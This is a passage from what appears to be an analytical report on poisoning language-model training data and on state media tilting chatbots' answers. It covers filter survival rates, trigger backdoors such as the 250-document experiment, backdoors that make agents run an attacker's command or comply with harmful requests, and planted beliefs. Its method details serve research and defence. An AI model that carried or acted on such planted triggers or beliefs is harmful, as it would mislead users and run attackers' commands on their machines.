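Since Graf and colleagues simulated their comments, it helps to look at text that people really have put online. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied tools that opponents of AI use against crawlers. One of them, Poison Fountain, serves fluent text with deliberate errors. The researchers ran its text, and a sample of ordinary crawled pages, through three open data pipelines:

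| Pipeline | Poison Fountain text that survived | Ordinary crawled pages that survived |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| FineWeb | 13.0% | 8.7% |
| C4 | 50.8% | 15.3% |

The ordinary pages did worse in two of the pipelines partly because most were not in English. A manual check found errors in about 70% of the Poison Fountain texts, but none of the pipelines removed a text for being wrong. Most removals came from a rule about how many words contain letters, and that rule rejected genuine technical documentation even more often. DCLM's 0.1% does not show that it is better at detecting false text, because its quality classifier, taken alone, rated 42.6% of the false text good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English pages.

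The 5.5% in Graf's estimate comes from one pipeline. Given the spread from 0.1% to 50.8%, another developer's filters could easily produce a figure many times higher or lower.

Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents made by such tools in the Common Crawl releases of January to June 2026. They also searched part of FineWeb, a finished training set that anyone can download, and found one such page among more than 443 million documents. Planted text can therefore reach a finished training set, though on this evidence very little of it does.

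Propaganda has made it at least part of the way into training data. DFRLab found about 40,000 English-language pages from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. State media text has gone further. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports 118 million articles from state outlets in the FineWeb collections, which had already been filtered.

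Finding a page in Common Crawl does not show that a particular model trained on it. To test whether Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, had trained on such pages, DFRLab gave it the opening of an article to continue. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. In the same test, the model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site run by the Russian operation Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages.

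DFRLab takes the second result as evidence that archiving a page is not enough to get it into the training data. That seems right, but models can repeat only a fraction of their training text, so Meta may have trained on those pages without the model memorising them. The test can't cover most of the Pravda network's output, which appeared after the model's data ends in December 2023.

### Does a planted preference last?

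Planted text matters only if it changes the model. Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes from scratch, mixing in text that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. This text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. For each pair of companies, they wrote 60 questions with biased answers, using 40 for poisoning and keeping 20 for the test. The test swapped the company names in each answer and recorded whether the model assigned a higher probability to the original or the swapped version. Clean models assigned the higher probability to the version favouring the attacker's company 51% to 57% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

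The table shows how many percentage points the lowest and highest doses added to that preference, averaged over the three pairs.

| Model size (parameters) | Before post-training, 0.001% poison | Before post-training, 0.1% poison | After post-training, 0.001% poison | After post-training, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
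| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Before post-training, the larger models were more sensitive to the lowest dose. After post-training, the effect of the lowest dose showed no clear trend with size, while the highest dose generally had less effect on the larger models. With only 20 test questions per pair, a shift of two or three points may be noise. The format of the poison also mattered. These figures are for text laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily spot and filter out. When Graf and colleagues used plain text without user and assistant labels, the 1.3-billion-parameter model finished 0.3 points below the clean one.

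The doses are also large compared with what 190,000 attempts would deliver. The largest model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even a 0.001% dose is about 520,000 tokens, or around 10,000 comments of the length Graf and colleagues used. In a training run the size of Olmo 3's, almost 6 trillion tokens, the same share would require more than a million surviving comments. Graf and colleagues show that comments can reach the training data and that a model can acquire a preference, but not that 250 comments would be enough to create one.

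### From car brands to politics

A preference for Citroën is easy to measure, and like a political leaning, it can be expressed in ordinary prose, with no trigger string for a filter to find. But the clean models had almost no preference between the companies, whereas a model's training data usually contains a great deal of argument about any major political issue. Yan and colleagues found it harder to bias a model on abortion than on Joe Biden or OpenAI, and suspected that the amount of existing argument was the reason. If they are right, the brand results are a better guide to how planted text would affect a model's opinion of an obscure minister or a little-reported incident than its opinion of abortion or immigration.

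Post-training may also differ. Graf and colleagues used general chat and safety data, while Anthropic, for example, trains its models to be even-handed about politics. That might weaken a planted political view faster than a planted view about cars, but nobody has tested this. The test also measured only which of two prewritten answers a model rated as more probable. A model can give one answer a slightly higher probability and still write a balanced reply to a voter's question.

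Graf and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested only open pipelines, and the companies behind the leading chatbots do not publish comparable survival rates for their private filters. Those filters could be stricter, but the companies' crawlers could also collect some planted text that open ones miss. For example, a crawler that runs the code in web pages would have collected the Glassbridge articles that Common Crawl missed.

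One developer has been unusually open about how it filters its training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model, describes removing Russian state propaganda, including content from EU-sanctioned domains and the Pravda network. Such a blocklist can exclude known propaganda sites, however well written their articles are, but not propaganda posted in the comments of a respectable newspaper.

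## How many poisoned documents does it take?

The number depends on what the documents are meant to do. An attacker may need only 250 to make a model write gibberish whenever it reads a nonsense phrase. Making a model describe Maren Holt more favorably probably takes more, and nobody has established how many. The figure of 250 comes from an experiment by Souly and colleagues that did not test opinions, although people now quote it about poisoning in general.

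### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained half of the models, covering all four sizes, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for getting the most out of a given amount of computing. The larger models in this half were therefore trained on far more clean text. The other half, which covered only the two smaller sizes, were trained on either half or twice as many tokens per parameter. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set, and ran every combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents three times.

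Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 tokens of random gibberish. To test whether a model had learned the pattern, the researchers measured the perplexity of its output, which is higher when the text is less predictable. They counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger, because the text was noticeably damaged by that point.

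The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, but the extra text did not protect it. If anything, the smallest model was the least affected. In Anthropic's published results, its perplexity rose by about 240 with 250 documents, while the larger models mostly ended between 400 and 500.

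Researchers had previously expressed the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. The 250 poisoned documents here averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000 tokens. In the 260-billion-token training set, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of that length, more than 600 times the number used. The table shows the same calculation for two much larger training sets.

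| Training set | 250 documents as a share of it | Documents needed to make up 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | 0.00016% | 155,000 |
| 6 trillion tokens (about the size of Olmo 3's) | 0.000007% | 3.6 million |
| 10 trillion tokens (the minimum for GPT-6 Astra) | 0.000004% | 6 million |

The last two rows show why the difference matters. An outsider can write 250 documents in an afternoon with a chatbot's help, but would struggle to place 6 million. If a constant number of documents were enough for every kind of poison, large models would be no harder to attack than small ones, and probably easier, since a larger training set gives the attacker more places to put the documents.

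Souly and colleagues checked the pattern with a second harmless behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, but the number needed was sometimes far more than 250. When the model was fed only poison for a few steps, a strong backdoor took four batches of 1,024 examples. Concentrating the poison this way seems wasteful. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour, however much poison each update contains.

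They also poisoned fine-tuning data, this time with a behaviour that matters more: complying with harmful requests when a trigger is present. They fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, and the amount of clean data made little difference. The curve they fitted to the results is

$$\text{success rate} = 0.86 \times n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. (Other formulas could fit the same results, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.) When they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, success passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 alike.

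### How well the backdoors lasted

These results are for models tested soon after poisoning. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text, the German backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Fine-tuning on clean data could weaken a backdoor more. When they put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and followed it with 100,000 clean examples, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero.

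The researchers then imitated the part of post-training that teaches a model acceptable behaviour, using questions in German with answers in English. About 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia. The test favoured the defender, because the examples contradicted the exact behaviour the researchers had planted. A developer who doesn't know that somebody has planted a view of Maren Holt can't write examples to counter it.

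Ordinary post-training may do less. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted the same kind of gibberish backdoor in models with up to 7 billion parameters, then put them through general training in helpfulness and safety. The backdoor survived when poison made up at least 0.001% of the training tokens, or one million out of 100 billion. The next dose down, 100,000 tokens, was not clearly effective. This fits well with Souly's results, where 420,000 tokens were enough and 168,000 were not.

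### Harder behaviours need more

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that the number may be roughly constant for a given behaviour without being anywhere near 250.

*SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant a backdoor in a model with 4 billion parameters, to make an AI agent take a hidden action. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, as Souly's results would predict. But no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when poison made up nearly half the data, and success became common only at about 1,000. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a narrower test than Souly's of whether the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant.

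*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. The researchers poisoned the pretraining data, then did full post-training on clean data. They counted the attack as successful on a prompt if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the attack succeeded on 20% of prompts when 0.1% of 100 billion pretraining tokens were poisoned, but on only 1.4% with 2,500 poisoned documents. Those documents had little effect even though they contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly's 250 documents. Part of the difference from Souly's result must come from the post-training, which Souly's main experiment left out. The 2,500-document result also comes from a single run.

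The same researchers also found that poison can work far better as ordinary prose than as sample conversations, a result more useful to a propagandist. The prose merely stated the rule, as in a technical note mentioning that a certain folder name calls for a certain command. In the 4-billion-parameter model, with the folder name as the trigger, prose succeeded on 92.7% of prompts and conversations on 3.2%. Such prose is also much harder to filter out than a chat log.

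### Changing a belief without a trigger

In all of these experiments, the model misbehaves only in response to a trigger. Changing a model's general opinion is a different aim, because the change has to show whenever anyone asks about the subject.

Zhang and colleagues also tested this. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, and devoted 0.1% of the training tokens to planted beliefs. Half of the beliefs were product preferences, such as HP printers over Epson ones, and half were factual errors, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Mount Everest. For each of the 100 comparisons, GPT-4o wrote 50 questions, each with the planted answer and its opposite. The researchers put 40 of the questions in the training data and used the other ten to compare the probabilities the model gave to the two answers.

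After post-training, the poisoned models still leaned towards the planted answers about both products and facts. But a fourth attack, a trigger meant to make the model ignore its safety training, did not measurably persist after post-training.

The 0.1% used to change beliefs comes to 100 million tokens, about 240 times the amount in Souly's 250 documents, but it was spread across 100 separate beliefs. If the researchers divided it evenly, each belief received about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the training data. That is only two or three times the amount Souly used to produce gibberish. Zhang and colleagues didn't test lower amounts for beliefs, so the minimum could be smaller still.

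The experiment also can't show whether the number or the proportion of poisoned documents matters. Every model read the same 100 billion tokens, so a dose of 0.1% was always 100 million tokens.

### Competing text

Opinions probably behave differently from rare triggers. If a trigger is a nonsense string that appears nowhere else on the web, the attacker wrote every example the model sees of what follows it. A developer can add a trillion tokens of clean text without weakening what the model learned, because none of that text contains the string.

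Holt's budget is another matter, since journalists, opponents and economists have all written about it. As a rough model, suppose that $k$ planted passages and $m$ other passages deal with the same question. The attacker's share of what the model reads about it is

$$s = \frac{k}{k+m}$$

For the nonsense string, $m$ is zero, so $s$ is always 1. For the budget, suppose the training set contains 250 planted passages and 10,000 others on the subject, so the attacker's share is 2.4%. If the developer's next training set is ten times as large and contains 100,000 other passages about the budget, the same 250 make up only 0.25%, and the attacker has to plant 2,500 to keep the same share. On this account, planting a trigger takes a constant number of passages, while planting an opinion takes a constant proportion of the text about the subject, not of the whole training set. This fits the weaker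 effect that Yan and colleagues found for abortion.

But models do more than count passages, and some evidence fits this account badly. Almost everyone writing on the web agrees that Everest is taller than Mont Blanc, yet Zhang and colleagues could still shift models' answers about facts of this kind. *Layer of Truth* (2025) calls it unclear whether repeated misinformation can overwrite what a model has already learned, so the finding by Zhang and colleagues needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

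In the brand experiments by Graf and colleagues, the effect tracked the number of planted tokens much better than their share of the training data, even without a trigger. In their smallest model, a 0.1% dose, or about 2.6 million tokens, added 18.6 percentage points to the planted preference before post-training. In their largest, a 0.01% dose, or about 5.2 million tokens, added 18.7 points. The match was similar at lower doses, where about 260,000 tokens added 9.5 points in the smallest model and 520,000 added 11.2 in the largest.

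One possible explanation is that the web contains few direct comparisons of Citroën and Renault, so $m$ was always small. Another is that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution. Either way, the constant number may apply to some opinions as well as to nonsense strings, at least before post-training. After post-training, even 52 million tokens moved the largest model by only 2.6 points, so a larger dose did not make the effect last. Zhang's larger models kept their planted beliefs. The two groups used different post-training data, which may explain some of the disagreement.

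Zhang's experiment used a million tokens per belief, equivalent to about 1,000 news articles of 750 words. If the effect depends on the number of poisoned documents, about 1,000 articles would be enough for a training set of any size. If it depends on their proportion, a training set of 10 trillion tokens would require about 100,000 articles. Both estimates count only articles that survive filtering and assume a subject no more contested than the ones Zhang used.

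The general quality of a model does seem to depend on proportion. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text when part of their training data was corrupted. The damage roughly followed

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $\Delta$ is the relative increase in perplexity, $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share, and $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. This is what one would expect for an effect that has to compete with everything else the model reads. Share also matters when a chatbot looks up documents to answer a contested question: in *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026), answers moved steadily further as the one-sided share of the documents rose from 6% to 19%.

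### Political opinions in fine-tuning

Few of the dose experiments have measured political opinion. The best-known one that did is *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024), now mainly of historical interest because it used older models, Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5. The researchers had GPT-4 write left-leaning and right-leaning answers to about 6,000 questions on six American political topics. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 answers that leaned one way on one topic. GPT-4 then labelled the model's new answers as left, neutral or right, and the researchers averaged the labels into a score from −1 (all left) to 1 (all right).

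The models moved in the intended direction on most topics, including topics absent from the fine-tuning data. For example, fine-tuning on right-leaning answers about race made GPT-3.5 strongly right-leaning on science. Some of its shifts were close to 2, the largest possible.

Chen and colleagues then trained Llama 2 on smaller amounts of partisan data. After 100 left-leaning answers about gender and sexuality, its score on immigration went from roughly neutral to about −0.7. After 100 right-leaning answers on the same topics, its immigration score hardly moved, though its scores on race and the economy moved substantially. In another test, they mixed 1,000 partisan answers with 52,000 general examples, and the model still shifted substantially, although the partisan answers made up only about 2% of the data. An outsider might hope to add that much unnoticed. Das and colleagues note that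 researchers usually keep poison at 5% or less in such tests, because an outsider who added more would risk alerting the developer.

The scores probably overstate how partisan the models would be in normal use. Chen and colleagues prompted the model to reflect "a distinct political ideology", which could be left, right or neutral, and to state its position clearly. A voter who asks about the budget gives no such instruction. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which side a model takes when pushed to declare one than of whether it would volunteer a view.

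Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) followed this up in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* with a finer scale, from the progressive left to the conservative right. They found that fine-tuning Phi-2, Mistral and Llama 3 instilled specific positions much better than telling the models which position to take.

Neither result carries over to the open web, because fine-tuning examples come late in training, belong to a small dataset, and are already written as questions and answers. A hundred web pages among billions would almost certainly not have the same effect as a hundred of these examples. The next section covers an experiment that used material much closer to real propaganda, 6,400 articles of Chinese state news.

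### Where the 250 figure gets stretched

The most common exaggeration is about size. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* says the result holds "regardless of model size", and TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* says the documents can disrupt models "regardless of their size". The researchers are partly responsible, since a post by two of Souly's co-authors uses nearly the same words and adds "or training data volume". The experiment covered four model sizes, and its largest training set was about a fortieth of the minimum OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra. The trend may well continue to that scale, but nobody has shown that it does.

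Other papers cite the 250-document result without saying which behaviour was tested. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, presents it as a general finding that the number of poisoned samples matters, not their share of the training data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) is more careful, noting that the target behaviour was producing gibberish and that the result does not prove an attacker could install something complex in a leading model with 250 documents.

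Souly and colleagues also state that they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic post-training, so their work does not show that 250 documents can corrupt a finished chatbot.

The claim that 250 articles or comments could turn a chatbot against a politician has the least support of all. Souly's 250 documents trained models to produce gibberish in response to a nonsense string, whereas this claim involves a plausible opinion about a subject that other people also write about. The 250 comments would also contain only around 3% as much text as Souly's documents, since a comment of the length Graf and colleagues used has about 50 tokens.

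Focusing on the number of documents may be a mistake. Anthropic argues that attackers' main difficulty is getting any of their text into the training data, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make that page longer.

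## Does state-controlled media already tilt models?

State-controlled media probably does tilt models already, though nobody seems to have planned it. The best evidence is *State media control influences large language models*, a set of six studies that Waight, Yang and colleagues published in *Nature* in May 2026. The studies test whether text that a government published affects the answers of commercial chatbots, whereas most of the poisoning experiments used text that researchers had prepared.

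Five of the six concern China, where the researchers could trace what the state had written. They collected two sets of "state-coordinated media", their term for news that a government has scripted or selected for publication. One contains 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022, which an earlier study had traced to scripts from the Communist Party's Publicity Department or another central body. Both commercial and party newspapers ran these articles, so readers could not always tell where they came from. The other set contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

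### State wording in an open training set

In the first study, the researchers searched for this material in CulturaX, an open training set built from Common Crawl that includes 189 million Chinese documents. They compared five-word sequences and counted two documents as a match if their overlap scored at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two research assistants checked a sample. Even among pairs just above the cutoff, one assistant saw signs that the documents had copied from each other or from a common source in 86% of cases, and the other did in 95%.

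About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. The rate was similar for documents about football or the weather. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, it ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the leader or institution.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company's site, a machine manufacturer's site and a site for reading fiction. Most of the matching pages shared only some passages with the state's articles. The researchers think stock official phrasing has spread across the Chinese web, mostly without anyone ordering each page to carry it. A blocklist like the one TildeOpen's developers used against Russian propaganda sites would therefore miss most of these pages.

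The paper also reports that the matches outnumber documents from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1, a figure that Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) repeats. This comparison is a little unfair because it identifies state material by shared wording but Wikipedia documents by web address. When the researchers matched Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio was still about 12 to 1.

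A government that controls the press can raise its share of the text about a subject by censoring other people's passages as well as by adding its own, whereas most propagandists, including ordinary data poisoners, can only add text.

### Phrases that commercial models have memorised

The second study looked for the same material in commercial models, using a completion test like the one DFRLab ran on Llama 3.1. The researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media, and about as many that were typical of other Chinese web text. They gave GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether each model wrote something close to the other ten. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state media phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases.

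Official slogans are repetitive, so one might suspect that the models were just guessing well. But the ordinary phrases were the more predictable ones. In a sample of about 9.5 million Chinese web documents, 44% of their openings had only one continuation, compared with 6% of the state openings. (The ordinary phrases included a lot of boilerplate, such as notices that a website does not endorse the articles it reprints.)

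The official wording was therefore probably in the models' training data, but it has spread so widely that we can't tell from a completed slogan which source it came from. The researchers also tested three-sentence passages chosen at random from scripted articles that many newspapers had printed. The models could reproduce some of these too, which is better evidence that the training data included whole articles.

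### Separating the script from the language

Training on state media may not have changed a model's answers. If the answers have become friendlier to China, the reason may be that people writing in Chinese tend to be friendlier to China, whether or not they are following a state script. The third study tries to separate these explanations.

The researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese, separately on three collections of Chinese text. They then post-trained every version on the same 6,706 mostly English instructions so that it could answer questions. The table shows how the versions answered one question, asked in Chinese, after 64,000 training examples.

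| Extra pretraining text | How the researchers chose it | Is China an autocracy? |
|---|---|---|
| None | (the original model) | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| General web text | Random CulturaX documents that did not resemble state-coordinated media, matched to the scripted articles in length | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| Unscripted news | Articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones in broad topic, year and length | No, a socialist state with a hybrid system |
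| Scripted news | Articles traced to a government script | No, a democratic country |

For each of 144 questions about China, GPT-4o compared each retrained version's answer with the original model's and picked the one more favourable to the Chinese government. Two equally favourable models would each win half the time. After training on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the retrained model won almost 80% of the comparisons. Training on the other two collections also made the model more favourable, but to a lesser degree.

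The general web text shows how much of the shift comes from training on any Chinese text, and the unscripted news shows how much state-controlled newspapers add when they write about similar subjects without a script. The researchers attribute the rest of the shift to the script.

Neither subtraction fully isolates the state's influence. The web documents match the scripted articles only in length, so they presumably contain much less about politics. The topic categories for the news articles are broad ("business and finance" is one), so the scripted articles may still contain more about China's leaders. But censors have already shaped the ordinary Chinese web, so some of what counts here as the general tone of Chinese comes from the state, and subtracting it understates the state's influence.

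The effect was strongest when the researchers asked in simplified Chinese, the script of the training articles. It carried over to traditional Chinese, then Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share progressively fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. It was weaker in English. The main results held when the researchers repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. When they translated the post-training instructions into Chinese, the effect shrank, so post-training in a language may offset part of what a model learned from that language's press.

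The 6,400 examples, each at most 512 tokens long, total no more than 3.3 million tokens, or about eight times the poison in Souly's 250 documents. But the model was trained on all of them at the end of its pretraining, and the researchers warn that text used late in training probably has more influence than text used early. In a commercial model's training data, state media is scattered among trillions of other tokens. The experiment shows that state scripts can tilt a model, but it doesn't measure how much they have tilted ChatGPT or Claude.

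### The same question in two languages

If state media affects commercial models, the models should describe China more favourably in Chinese than in English. The fourth study tests this prediction. The researchers registered their plan in advance, then put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which answer was originally in Chinese.

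On average, 75.3% of the assistants judged the answer originally written in Chinese to be more favourable to China. For questions about other countries and their leaders, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. This rules out the explanation that the model is simply more positive about everything in Chinese.

The researchers then ran a larger test with AI models as judges. The Chinese-language answer about China was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. A check against human ratings gave similar results.

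These percentages measure how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, not by how much. A model whose Chinese answers were always slightly more favourable would score 100%.

For the fifth study, the researchers replaced their own questions with real ones that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. They took 822 from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All four models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. However, the researchers estimated that only 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat were about Chinese politics. In nearly half of those, the user wanted the chatbot to write something, often for school or work, and in about 30% they wanted information or an opinion.

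These two studies show a difference between languages, but they can't show what caused it. The cause could be Chinese state media or patriotism among people who write in Chinese. Developers may also put less effort into post-training their models in Chinese than in English.

### Comparing 37 countries

People are patriotic in countries with a free press too, so comparing countries helps to tell some of these explanations apart. The sixth study covers 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. The researchers used 4,941 prompts in total to ask the same four models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in both English and the national language. They compared the results with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index, compiled by Reporters Without Borders.

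The models tended to give more favourable answers in the national language of countries where the press was less free. The group with the least press freedom contained India, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Türkiye, Turkmenistan and Vietnam. In the group with the most, which included Norway and Estonia, the national language made little difference or made the answers slightly less favourable.

The researchers asked about the United States and China in all the national languages to test whether the models simply write more flatteringly in languages such as Turkmen. The pattern mostly disappeared, although answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom were somewhat more favourable to China. The original pattern held under other measures of media freedom. It also held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the language of comparison, except for Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese. It was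 much weaker for questions about leaders, especially with the Claude models, which tended to avoid judging politicians.

This is still a correlation across 37 countries, and countries with unfree presses differ from the others in many ways besides press freedom. Some of their languages also have little text online, which a later section discusses. Waight and colleagues suggest that competing news outlets print more bad news, which would make a model harsher about Norway when prompted in Norwegian. If so, the correlation partly reflects critical journalism in free countries rather than propaganda in unfree ones.

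Comparing a commercial model with a copy trained without any state-controlled media would settle the matter, but only the model's developer could do this. Waight and colleagues instead argue that state influence best explains all six results together, though they concede that each alone could have other explanations. That seems right, because the controlled experiment shows that scripted news can have the effect, and the audits find the pattern it would produce. But the causal evidence comes from small open models, and the evidence about commercial models is still correlational.

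### Results on newer models

The audits used very old models, from 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of the paper's co-authors, has since repeated the main audits on newer models and reports that the findings hold. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the answers in its national language tended to be. The correlation across 38 countries (apparently the original 37 plus China) was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Every newer model was still more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

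*Cross-National Audit*, which documents the country comparison, lists GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 among the newer models. The method also changed. A panel of six AI models judged most of the answers, and the researchers excluded any question that a model refused in either language, whereas the original study had kept refusals in. GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of the questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, refused 33.6%, so DeepSeek's result rests on a much more selective set. None of the replications covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

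Messing also found that newer models complete memorised phrases far more often than older ones did. Larger models do tend to memorise more, but the comparison isn't exact because the newer models received a different prompt. *Memorization Evidence* explains that some of them would otherwise comment on the phrase in English instead of continuing it. The comparison between state phrases and ordinary ones doesn't have this problem, and there the models again completed state phrases at least as often as ordinary ones.

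A test that looks for a gap between languages can miss a slant that is equally strong in each. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, was strongly favourable to China in both languages, and its English answers contained official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". This result does not show that training data caused the slant, because Chinese developers also answer to Chinese regulators, who can influence a model directly.

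### Influence without intent

Nobody has shown that the Chinese state wrote its newspaper scripts with language models in mind. Many of them predate ChatGPT, and they were written for Chinese citizens. Waight and colleagues describe the influence so far as indirect and unintentional, and write that the mechanism resembles data poisoning but does not require intent. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a shorter account for general readers, they say that governments trying to control what their own citizens read may "inadvertently" shape the training data in their language.

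The effect on the user, which the researchers call laundering, is similar either way. When the model cites no source, a user may mistake a state newspaper's view for a neutral expert's judgement.

They also worry that once a government learns its domestic propaganda has been influencing foreign chatbots, it will have a new reason to publish more of it, keep it free to read and repeat the same phrases. In *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, Hendrix (2026) interprets the results as a sign that investments in state-run media "are paying dividends in the age of AI". That may be true, but the six studies did not measure what that media cost or whether the chatbots' answers persuaded anyone.

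The economics of news also help governments that have their own media. State outlets often don't need subscription income, so they can leave their articles open to everyone, including AI companies' crawlers. Most major legacy news sites block these crawlers because the companies don't pay for access, according to *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank.

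Waight and colleagues expect this kind of influence to be strongest where an institution produces a lot of text on a subject, words it consistently, and writes in a language that is little used outside the country and underrepresented in training data. Governments could deliberately produce more text and word it more consistently. A later section on deliberate attempts to shape chatbots' answers covers whether China already does this.

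### Would the same test find slant from democracies?

Some critics think the research examines slant in only one direction. The flyingpenguin blog post *State Media Control Influences LLMs* argues that the criteria the paper applies to Chinese propaganda apply just as well to American narratives in English-language sources. Its main example is the flattering story Americans usually hear about George Washington and slavery.

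The study of 37 countries includes democracies and ranks countries by press freedom, not by system of government, which is why India is in the lowest group. But it leaves out the United States and Britain, because English belongs to no single country, and it uses English answers as the baseline for all the other countries. The comparison would therefore miss a slant shared by most English-language text. Using Spanish or Chinese as the baseline instead shows that the pattern does not depend on English, but not whether the English answers were themselves slanted.

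Loaiza (2025) provides some evidence that home bias also occurs outside autocracies. Five of the six models in that study rated press freedom in their home countries more favourably than their ratings of other countries would predict, by up to 260%.

Waight and colleagues also tested models on childhood vaccination and found American influence. They asked three models, in the main languages of 59 countries, at what age children should receive particular doses. All three gave the US schedule more often than any other answer, and GPT-4o gave it 68.8% of the time. This is partly because many countries follow the same schedule, but where a country's official advice differed from the American advice, the models still gave the American answer between 51% and 69% of the time.

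The result supports the researchers' broader claim that any institution with enough text online, including one in a democracy, can influence a model, even though no American official scripted those answers for foreign parents and the age for a vaccine dose is not a political opinion. The critics' argument is weaker when it equates the Washington story with a Publicity Department script. An American historian can publish a hostile account of Washington, and crawlers can collect it along with the flattering ones, but Chinese censors can remove a hostile account of Xi Jinping before any crawler reaches it.

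## How does planted text enter answers through live search?

Live search can put a planted claim into a chatbot's answers within a day, whereas the influence that Waight and colleagues studied builds up over years.

### From question to answer

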